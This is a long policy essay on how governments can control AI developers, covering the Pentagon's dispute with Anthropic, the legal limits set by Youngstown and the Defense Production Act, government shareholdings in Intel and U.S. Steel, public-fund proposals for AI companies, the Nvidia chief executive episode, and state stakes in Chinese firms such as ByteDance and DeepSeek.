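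The act's power over an AI developer depends on what the government demands. The easiest case is an order for a product the company already sells. If computing power were short, a president could probably make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers, much as he could make a steel company fill the army's orders first.

An order for the same product without its usage limits is harder to judge. Because the two bans were only contract terms, Anthropic could have removed them without any engineering. The government could argue that the act lets a president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the power to put government orders first does not include the power to change the contract's terms. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders partly support Anthropic, since they generally let a supplier reject an order if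 the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the supplier does not supply the item. But the department can change its rules, and a court might not treat a ban on certain military uses as an ordinary term of sale.

An order to build a different model would be the hardest to defend. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at an AI lab, describes a scenario in which the Pentagon gets the newest Claude without contract limits, but the model refuses some tasks. The refusals are in the weights, so the government has to demand a retrained version. Anthropic replies that no such product exists and that officials cannot specify it, because nobody fully understands how a model's values and abilities are connected. The company might also argue that forcing it to train Claude to behave differently would be compelled speech, a question courts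 have not settled.

The act also excludes contracts of employment, so a president cannot use a priority order to force a particular researcher to do the work. In jhallard's thought experiment, the company eventually delivers the retrained model, but takes twice as long as usual, and several senior researchers leave. In the same scenario, a model seized earlier would have fallen behind the best commercial systems within about three months. An AI developer's value lies largely in its next model, so seizing one differs from seizing a steel mill, which can go on making the same steel.

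### What *Youngstown* forbids

Without a suitable law, a president might claim that his own powers were enough. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle to that claim. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman.

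Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a test that judges still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. The original Defense Production Act included a procedure for seizing property, but Truman did not follow it, and Congress let the seizure power lapse in 1953.

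A president who seized Claude's weights without authorization from Congress, because he thought the country needed them, would therefore probably lose in court. *Youngstown* would not stop Congress from passing a law that allowed the seizure, though the Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took.

*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic fight a ban on buying its products. The company argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. Anthropic defeated the agencies' bans on other grounds, mainly free speech. Procurement law may offer more protection than *Youngstown* against such a ban. Section 3252 covers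 only the Pentagon. Lawfare, a legal website, argued that a government-wide ban under the other supply-chain law would also need orders from the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The case for the government starts with accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that officials accountable to the public must make decisions about war. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

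Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack may not have time to call. Letting companies set such limits would also protect those with worse motives than Anthropic's. A chief executive with investments in a hostile country could refuse to let the military use his AI to defend that country's neighbours.

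Anthropic's defenders can answer that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The executive branch is the first to judge what the law allows, and much of its surveillance is secret. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap before Congress regulates it, a promise to obey the law gives people little protection.

A developer's ability to refuse certain military uses was a weak check in 2026 because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. It would be a much stronger check if one developer were far ahead, but then a few executives would hold a veto over national defence, which is what Hegseth objected to. An act of Congress banning particular uses would bind every supplier, whatever its executives thought of those uses.

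Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and the accountability argument supports that right. But the argument does not justify punishing a company for declining to sell, because the right to refuse a contract means little if the government can threaten a company's other business whenever it refuses.

### Pressure without a contract

The government also gained a say over the release of commercial AI products outside of contract disputes. In June 2026, it used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to limit two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials said users might get around the models' safety restrictions. They lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful,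 judge rules*.

OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A request has no legal force, but a developer that has watched officials try to cut off a rival has reason to agree. Requests also leave less for a court to review, because a company that consents has no penalty to appeal, whereas Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's order. If officials had good evidence that a model was dangerous, a quick informal delay could be better than a long legal fight. But outsiders cannot easily tell a safety concern from a political favour.

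On 29 September, four days after the D.C. ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its effect will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and whether the government treats companies differently if they ignore it.

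In November, news reports described a list of AI "national champions", companies that a state singles out for support. Such a list could influence even companies that the government never threatens, because a company that hopes for contracts, faster permits or help abroad has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides who is on it.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts. The largest was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is about $100 million a year, or 0.12% of the company's revenue run rate in October 2026. The damage to its other business was potentially much larger. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures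 would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Investors do not seem to have been deterred. Bloomberg Law put Anthropic's value at $380 billion on the day the ultimatum expired, and the company's share sale in November valued it at about $1.1 trillion. But Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Anthropic's growth therefore shows only that it could survive a month of the boycott and a long lawsuit, not that it could have survived a permanent boycott that reached its suppliers of computing power. A smaller developer might have given in before a judge could act.

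It is less clear whether the government's treatment of Anthropic changed other companies' terms. Hegseth had already demanded the same clause from everyone in his January memorandum, and he claimed that other suppliers had never objected to the uses that worried Anthropic. If so, they had little to give up. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. This suggests that the penalties could discourage other companies from speaking out, but it doesn't show that any of them rewrote a contract.

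### Who controlled Claude

The dispute changed some parts of control over Claude and left others alone.

| Question | Answer before the dispute | Effect of government pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits? | Anthropic's shareholders | None on ownership; some lost sales |
| Who appoints and dismisses the managers? | Anthropic's board | None |
| Who decides what the developer trains and releases? | Anthropic | The government limited two models for a few weeks in June |
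| Who may use the most capable version, and for what? | Anthropic set the terms, and customers could go elsewhere | The Pentagon barred Claude from defence work; Anthropic kept its two limits |
| Who can see inside? | Anthropic, with the Pentagon and cloud companies testing models before military use | No new right to inspect; the accord provides for an outside auditor |

Hegseth did not get what he asked for. Anthropic kept both bans, and the Pentagon gave up a model it had praised three days earlier. The Pentagon still wanted some of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, in April. By the middle of that month, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it.

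Inspection remained a problem for both sides. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not check Claude the way it checks hardware, according to International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic*. Lin replied in her ruling that the government had not explained why its usual pre-deployment tests were inadequate. Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was respecting the two bans.

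## Government shares in AI companies

The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic without owning any shares in it. The same administration had already begun buying shares in other companies, mostly makers of chips and metals, and from June 2026 Donald Trump talked about doing the same with AI developers. Shares would give the government a claim on AI income. Whether they would also give it control depends on the terms, which were almost opposite in two deals from 2025.

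### A tenth of Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. The terms that Intel (2025) announced made the government a passive owner, with no board seat, no other governance rights and no special access to information. The government also promised to vote with Intel's directors on matters that need shareholders' approval, with limited exceptions.

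The government bought its stake in Intel with money from existing programmes. According to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), $5.7 billion came from CHIPS and Science Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Grants already paid brought the government's total investment to $11.1 billion (Price and Liedtke, 2025). In return for the shares, the government gave up its rights to reclaim some of the earlier grants and to share in profits from the projects they funded, according to BetaNews. The shares gave it a claim on Intel's value, but giving up those rights reduced its leverage over how Intel used the money.

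The voting promise strengthens Intel's managers. If every shareholder votes and the directors need a simple majority, the government's 9.9% is already on their side, so opponents need 50 of the remaining 90.1 percentage points, or about 55.5% of everyone else's votes. In a filing quoted in TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*, Intel warned investors that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

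The government also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each within five years. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel could still sell most of the foundry, but if it did so while its shares stood at $95, the government could buy $22.8 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

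The contract gives the United States ownership of a tenth of Intel but very little control, although Trump wrote that the country "fully owns and controls" that share. His influence over Intel's management was most visible before the government owned a stake. He had called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged ties to China, and then met him at the White House. "He walked in wanting to keep his job," Trump said afterwards, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). That account may be incomplete, since *The White House reportedly discussing taking a stake in Intel* (Duffy and Mattingly, 2025) cited people familiar with the talks who said that Intel had come to the meeting ready to discuss investments and partnerships.

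The purchase has done very well as an investment. Intel sold new shares at $95 in August 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha, a website that tracks company filings. At that price, the government's shares were worth $41.2 billion, or $32.3 billion more than it paid. Trump has put the gain at about $60 billion, which would require a share price of about $159 unless he was also counting the warrant.

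### A veto over U.S. Steel

U.S. Steel has the opposite arrangement. Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company in June 2025 and owns all of its ordinary shares, so it keeps the profits. To win approval for the purchase, it gave the US government a single golden share. The president, or someone he chooses, must consent before U.S. Steel moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changes its name, cuts the investment it has promised, or sends production or jobs abroad. The share also restricts plant closures and lets the government appoint one director.

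In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but it reversed the decision after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly warned that Trump would use the golden share to block it. The government could overrule the company's managers on a particular plant even though it had put no money into U.S. Steel. Its $8.9 billion holding in Intel does not give it that power.

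The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted 41 companies in which the government had acquired stakes during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money went to Intel. The other stakes include about 2% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and 10% of Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, said the administration had acquired the stakes without approval from Congress. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, the government bought stakes in hundreds of banks under a programme that Congress had authorised.

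### Proposals for AI developers

In April 2026, OpenAI itself published a paper proposing a public wealth fund, which would invest on citizens' behalf so that they shared in the income from AI. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting a more specific plan in which each leading developer would give 5% of its shares to a US government fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

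Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted a much larger public share, 50%. On 5 June, a few days after Sanders made his case for public ownership, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In an interview with TIME published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, also reported that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company.

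By late November Trump had turned his attention to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use. He told CNBC that he would have "loved" to own part of it but worried about accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Semafor reported on 1 December that he was seriously considering the idea, though he had not raised it with the company. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* noted that no details of the stake's size, structure or timing had emerged.

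| Proposal | What is on the record | What is uncertain | Would Congress have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | OpenAI published the idea | Whether the government will adopt it | Yes, to pay money out to citizens |
| 5% of each leading developer | No formal offer | Press reports say Altman floated it | Yes, to force a developer that refused |
| 50% public ownership | Sanders called for it | Whether Congress would pass it | Yes |
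| Trump's remarks on stakes | He has said several times that he might | Which companies, how much and on what terms | Yes, unless he finds money or authority in existing law |

The Intel deal did not need a new law because the government could pay for the shares with grants that Congress had already funded. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* pointed out that the government has given Nvidia no such grants. The lack of grants would also be an obstacle with OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would cost $62.5 billion, about seven times the price of the Intel shares. A president cannot spend that much without an appropriation from Congress.

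A gift of shares would spare the government the cost of buying them, but a developer that gives away billions of dollars of stock will probably hope for something in return, such as government contracts or a federal law cancelling state AI rules. The gift could buy influence more effectively than the election spending of 2026, because it would go directly to the government and would keep growing in value if the developer did well.

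Taking half of an AI company against its will would be much harder. Under *Youngstown*, a president would probably need Congress to authorise it, and shareholders would demand compensation. For half of OpenAI, that would be $625 billion at current prices. Supporters might call the transfer a tax payable in shares, and courts would have to decide whether it was one.

The government can also take AI income without owning shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a share of such proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. These payments resemble a cash-flow right, but the government gets them by controlling the licences.

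### What each American would receive

The reported 5% offer came when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, which made the stake worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of some 341 million US residents. A 50% stake would have been worth about $1,250 per resident. These figures are the one-off value of the shares, not yearly payments. OpenAI makes losses, so a fund would have to sell some of its shares to pay people now.

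A fund can't keep paying out money if it sells everything, so the table applies Alaska's withdrawal rate to AI shares. Since 1976, the state has put part of its oil income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in a wide range of assets around the world. The state may now withdraw about 5% of the fund's average recent value each year.

| Holding | Value of 5%, per resident | Yearly payment | Value of 50%, per resident | Yearly payment |
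|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852bn | $125 | $6 | $1,250 | $62 |
| OpenAI at $1.25tn | $183 | $9 | $1,830 | $92 |
| OpenAI at $1.25tn and Anthropic at $1.3tn | $374 | $19 | $3,740 | $187 |

Alaska was able to pay each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025 because its fund held more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $108,000 each. A national fund paying out 5% a year, the same rate as Alaska's, would need $6.8 trillion to pay every US resident $1,000 a year. For a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth that much, the two companies would have to be worth $136 trillion if the fund owned 5% of them, more than fifty times their present value, or $13.6 trillion if it owned half, a little over five times. A 5% share is therefore close to symbolic unless AI companies come to dominate the world economy. A 50% share could matter after a few more years of fast growth, though the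 prospect of the transfer might lower the companies' value beforehand.

The payments would also be riskier than Alaska's, because a fund that held only AI shares would shrink whenever investors lost faith in the industry. But those shares could protect people if AI took over so much work that wages fell, because the companies that owned the AI would probably become more valuable at about the same time. A broad fund would offer less protection, since some of its other companies would lose customers when wages fell.

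Alaska's experience also shows that a fund does not guarantee a dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for dividends during a budget crisis, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on an annual decision by the legislature. Most of the yearly withdrawal from the fund now pays for public services. Federal lawmakers would also be tempted to spend an AI fund's money on public services instead of dividends, since the US government spends far more than it collects.

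If a federal fund owned half of OpenAI and Anthropic, withdrawing 5% of its value a year would raise about $64 billion, or 1.2% of federal receipts. That is still too little to make the US government depend on AI the way an oil state depends on oil.

### When shares bring control

A 5% non-voting stake would give the government income but no say in a developer's decisions, and officials would see only the information that other shareholders see.

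Half of the shares could give the government control, but only if those shares carried enough votes. In a company with one vote per share, an owner of exactly 50% can block any proposal but needs one more vote to pass its own. Many small shareholders don't vote, however. If the owners of only four-fifths of the other shares voted, the government would win with 50% of all possible votes to their 40%, and could choose the whole board.

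A law that gave the government half of the economic value of OpenAI and Anthropic would leave their management in place unless it also changed the rules on who controls them. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry about 25% of the votes, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the directors. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. The percentage in Sanders's proposal therefore matters less for control than how the law would treat special shares, the trust and the foundation.

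| Question | 5% without votes | 50% with power to elect the board | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits? | The state gets a twentieth | The state gets half | The other owners keep nearly all of them |
| Who appoints and dismisses the managers? | No change | Directors chosen by the state | The state may get one director |
| Who decides what the developer trains and releases? | No change | Managers who answer to those directors | The state can block decisions named in the terms |
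| Who may use the most capable version, and for what? | No change | Those managers set the terms | The state can block sales or uses named in the terms |
| Who can see inside? | No change | The state, through its directors | The state, if it has a director or a right to inspect |

In the two stronger arrangements, "the state" would in practice mean the president or officials he can dismiss. At U.S. Steel, the president himself gives or withholds consent. If the government had held a majority of the votes at Anthropic in February 2026, the directors it chose could have told Dario Amodei to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, or replaced him. Hegseth would not have needed an ultimatum, and Anthropic would have had no reason to sue. A later president could have used the same votes to deny political opponents the best models.

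A golden share could be useful if its terms were narrow. A veto over selling a developer to foreign buyers, or over moving its weights abroad, would give the president little power over what the models do for Americans. But a veto over releases would give him a lot of power, because he could delay one company's products and approve another's.

The law could also limit the president's control over the government's shares. Congress could give them to trustees with fixed terms whom the president could not easily remove, if the courts allowed it. Congress could also require the trustees to vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so that the fund would collect its income without changing the balance of power among the other owners. With 9.9% of Intel voting that way, opponents of the directors would again need 50% of the other votes instead of 55.5%.

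### The government as owner and regulator

The main objection to public shareholdings is that the government regulates the companies it would own shares in. DeHaven compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". The Commerce Department already holds the Intel shares, and it decides which chips American companies may sell to China. If it bought shares in Nvidia too, each restriction on Nvidia's exports could reduce the value of its investment.

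The same conflict could weaken AI safety rules. Suppose a rule would delay a dangerous model and lower OpenAI's value by a tenth. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $6.25 billion on paper, and one with 50% would lose $62.5 billion. Officials might still impose the rule, but the potential loss would give them a new reason to hesitate and the company a new argument against it.

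Supporters can reply that the government already has a financial interest in companies' success because it collects 21% of their taxable profits, a larger share than a 5% stake would provide. But the corporate tax applies to every profitable company, so the government gains little from helping one at the expense of a similar rival. A shareholding in OpenAI alone would make OpenAI's success worth more to the government than Anthropic's. Altman's reported proposal partly avoids this problem because every leading developer would contribute the same percentage, though a new company that had given no shares would still compete against companies the government partly owned.

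Two officials have objected to parts of the idea. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, opposed government stakes in AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in August 2025 that he did not think Nvidia needed financial support, according to Trend's *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia*. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reported what looks like the same remark as if it were new, so it is unclear whether he still objects.

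Bessent assumed that the government buys shares to support companies that need help, as Intel did. Trump also seems to want a return on investment. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in 2025 that "he'd love a stake in every company that's doing well", according to Reuters' *Trump would love a stake in every successful company, says USTR*. That motive fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia better than rescue does.

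The best argument for public ownership is that a few people could otherwise keep most of the gains from a technology that might put many others out of work. A tax on profits collects little while developers are losing money, even if rising share prices are making their owners rich. Government-owned shares would give the public some of that increase. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's stock, but people who depend on their wages often have the least money to invest.

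This is a strong argument for sharing the income, but not for giving officials votes or vetoes, because citizens would receive the same money from non-voting shares with less risk that a president would use the companies for his own purposes. If the government wants control for other reasons, such as safety or defence, it can ask Congress for rules that apply to all developers, including those in which it owns no shares.

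### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 Trump helped to change Nvidia's management, although the government owned no shares in the company. Nvidia is important to every leading AI developer, so the episode is a useful test of how much influence a president can have without government ownership.

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years. On 8 November he apologised to employees for being unfaithful to his wife, after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US officials suspected the executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that the directors opened an inquiry but said they had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. They accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November.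 Some reports called it a removal, but Nvidia announced it as a resignation and gave no reason. Its chairman, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back.

Five days later, the board voted unanimously for Huang's return. Nvidia said it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump told CNBC "I spoke to them" and "I convinced them", according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). He also said the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Business Today's *‘When elephants dance…’* (2026).

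The evidence for other parts of the story varies. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* separates several confirmed facts from unverified claims, and Huang added some details when he testified to the Senate on 3 December.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Senior officials gave the directors input before the vote | Nvidia's announcement |
| Trump pressed for Huang's return | His public statements; the White House called him "totally involved" |
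| Vice President JD Vance offered the directors access to officials who could reassure them | Huang's testimony |
| Trump telephoned into the board meeting | Semafor's unnamed sources; Trump would not confirm it |
| Trump acted despite concerns in his own security agencies | The New York Times' unnamed sources |
| The former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence | Unproven; the FBI was investigating, and China denies it |
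| Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China | Unproven; the Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful |

Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also said he did not think he had given the Megaspeed executive sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

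Trump's motives are also uncertain. He said publicly that the country needed Huang's leadership and that China might try to recruit him. Mediafax's *JD Vance ar fi jucat un rol important* cites unnamed Politico sources who said Trump and Vance valued Huang as a supporter of open-source AI models. Trump also had a possible financial interest. CBS News reported that his disclosures showed he personally held Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, and the price rose about 30% on the day Huang returned. The White House said outside institutions manage Trump's investments independently and denied any conflict of interest. Huang testified that he did not know about the holding and did not believe Trump expected anything in return.

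The fall in Nvidia's share price after Huang left may have given the directors their own reason to change their minds. Trump himself said that the sharp fall made the board easier to convince, so the vote does not prove that his lobbying was decisive. But the government could assure the directors that Huang was not facing criminal charges, which no shareholder could do. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials had spent several days giving such assurances. Without them, the directors would have risked appointing a chief executive whom prosecutors might soon charge.

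Nvidia also depends on the government for export licences and has to cooperate with its investigators. Its directors would have known this even without threats from officials. Trump had no votes, but he had more influence over the choice of chief executive than a shareholder would have had with 9.9% of the votes and a promise to support the board.

Congress has some power to examine what happened. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), senators discussed ordering Nvidia's directors to testify, and the banking committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. When the government bought its Intel shares, securities law required Intel to publish the main terms. Nvidia has not disclosed which officials spoke to its directors or what those officials said.

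## AI developers tied to the state in China and the United Arab Emirates

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and a judge suspended the government's measures within a month. An AI developer in China or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could not count on similar protection from the courts. The Chinese Communist Party governs China without competitive national elections and oversees its courts. The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies, and its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, also rules Abu Dhabi, the richest of them. Most leading Chinese developers are private companies that officials supervise from outside. In Abu Dhabi, members of the ruling family chair the companies.

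### A 1% share of a ByteDance subsidiary

The best-documented Chinese golden share is in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which runs the video apps TikTok and Douyin and the chatbot Doubao. On 30 April 2021 the subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold a 1% stake to a company owned by three state bodies, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). The three were the state broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund controlled by the national internet regulator. The stake let them name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The two sides had agreed on it in late 2019, according to a Reuters report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

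The state paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to company register records cited in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The subsidiary had just raised its registered capital, the sum its owners formally commit to it, to 200 million yuan. The price was exactly 1% of that, so it seems to reflect the registered capital rather than the value of the business.

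The state chose Wu Shugang, who had supervised online commentary for the internet regulator, as one of the three directors. According to a student brief from GW Law, he has the right to chair a "content safety committee". The Financial Times reported that he also has a say over business strategy. He cannot win a vote alone, so his influence depends largely on what the other two directors think would happen if they ignored him. By comparison, the US government's 9.9% stake in Intel came with no board seat.

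According to Euronews (2021), ByteDance said its main Chinese subsidiary ran only some of its video and information platforms in China and held some of the licences they need. The state has no share in the holding company, which includes the overseas businesses. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Congress that the Party had no voting rights in ByteDance. He was right about the holding company, but Business Insider pointed to the state's board seat in the Chinese subsidiary. That seat can matter to the whole group, because ByteDance can't operate those video and information platforms in China without the licences.

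The Chinese government has made similar arrangements at Tencent and Alibaba, which also develop AI models. Its reported rights at ByteDance concern content and strategy, and it acquired its share before ByteDance launched its chatbot, Doubao. The share is therefore better evidence of how the state polices online media than of state influence over how a company trains AI.

### Controls that need no shares

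The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a workplace with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation, and Chinese company law obliges the employer to let it operate. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In private companies, its formal role is weaker, mainly to guide the company and see that it obeys the law, but its members may hold powerful jobs. According to Sayari (2026), a company that sells data on corporate ownership, ByteDance's committee secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also its editor-in-chief, and so oversaw what its platforms published.

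China also requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. A technical standard from 2024 sets two refusal tests, each using a random sample of at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the developer keeps. In the first test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. In the second, it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second test prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything political.

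The 2023 rules exempt research and models not offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can train a model and use it internally without this approval. The rules give officials strong control over what Chinese users read, but much less over how capable a model becomes.

Chinese officials can also restrict where people and companies go. According to press reports in March 2025, based on unnamed sources, the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. A founder who wants to escape official control by selling to a foreign buyer may therefore need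 those officials' permission.

### DeepSeek's new shareholders

DeepSeek shows how much freedom a private developer can have under these rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside investment until June 2026. He changed his mind mainly to keep staff, according to *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) from ciw.news, a newsletter that compiles press reports. Researchers had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and DeepSeek could not offer convincing share options until investors had valued the company.

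The June round raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued DeepSeek at $52–59 billion.

| Investor | Contribution | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20bn yuan | Keeps control |
| Tencent | 10bn yuan | No votes; cannot sell for five years |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5bn yuan | The same |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | About 3bn yuan each | The same |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | About 1bn yuan | Owns shares directly, with votes; can sell at any time |

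The commercial investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and do not own DeepSeek shares directly. He controls about 84% of the company, according to ciw.news. The Information reported the terms, but Reuters could not independently confirm them, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

The state fund put in one billion yuan (roughly $145 million), about 2% of the money raised. At those valuations, that would buy about a quarter of 1% of DeepSeek. If its votes match its shares, the fund can't decide anything. Its direct stake may be more useful for getting information, since Chinese company law entitles direct shareholders in a company of this type to read minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. Tencent invested ten times as much, but through Liang's partnership, so it has no such right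 unless he grants it.

The June figures may understate the state's current position. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, including money from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Any votes those institutions received would add to the fund's.

In public, Liang has kept to his own plans. He repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). He also said he would put research ahead of short-term profit and keep building open-source models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026). In April, DeepSeek had released V4, then the largest model whose weights anyone could download.

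Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can recall the model or control what others do with it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided. Chinese officials could still stop DeepSeek from releasing its next model.

It is hard to tell whether the government respects DeepSeek's independence or simply likes what the company does. V4 runs on Huawei chips, and free Chinese models take customers from American companies. Both suit a government that wants to rely less on American technology. The answer would be clearer if Liang wanted to release a model that officials wanted to keep secret.

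### Unrest, police contracts and AI companies

The comparison with oil states could not test the forecast that AI would help rulers suppress revolt. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested a small part of that forecast by studying facial recognition in China. It examined whether unrest led local governments to buy the technology, whether the technology then reduced unrest, and whether the contracts helped the companies that won them.

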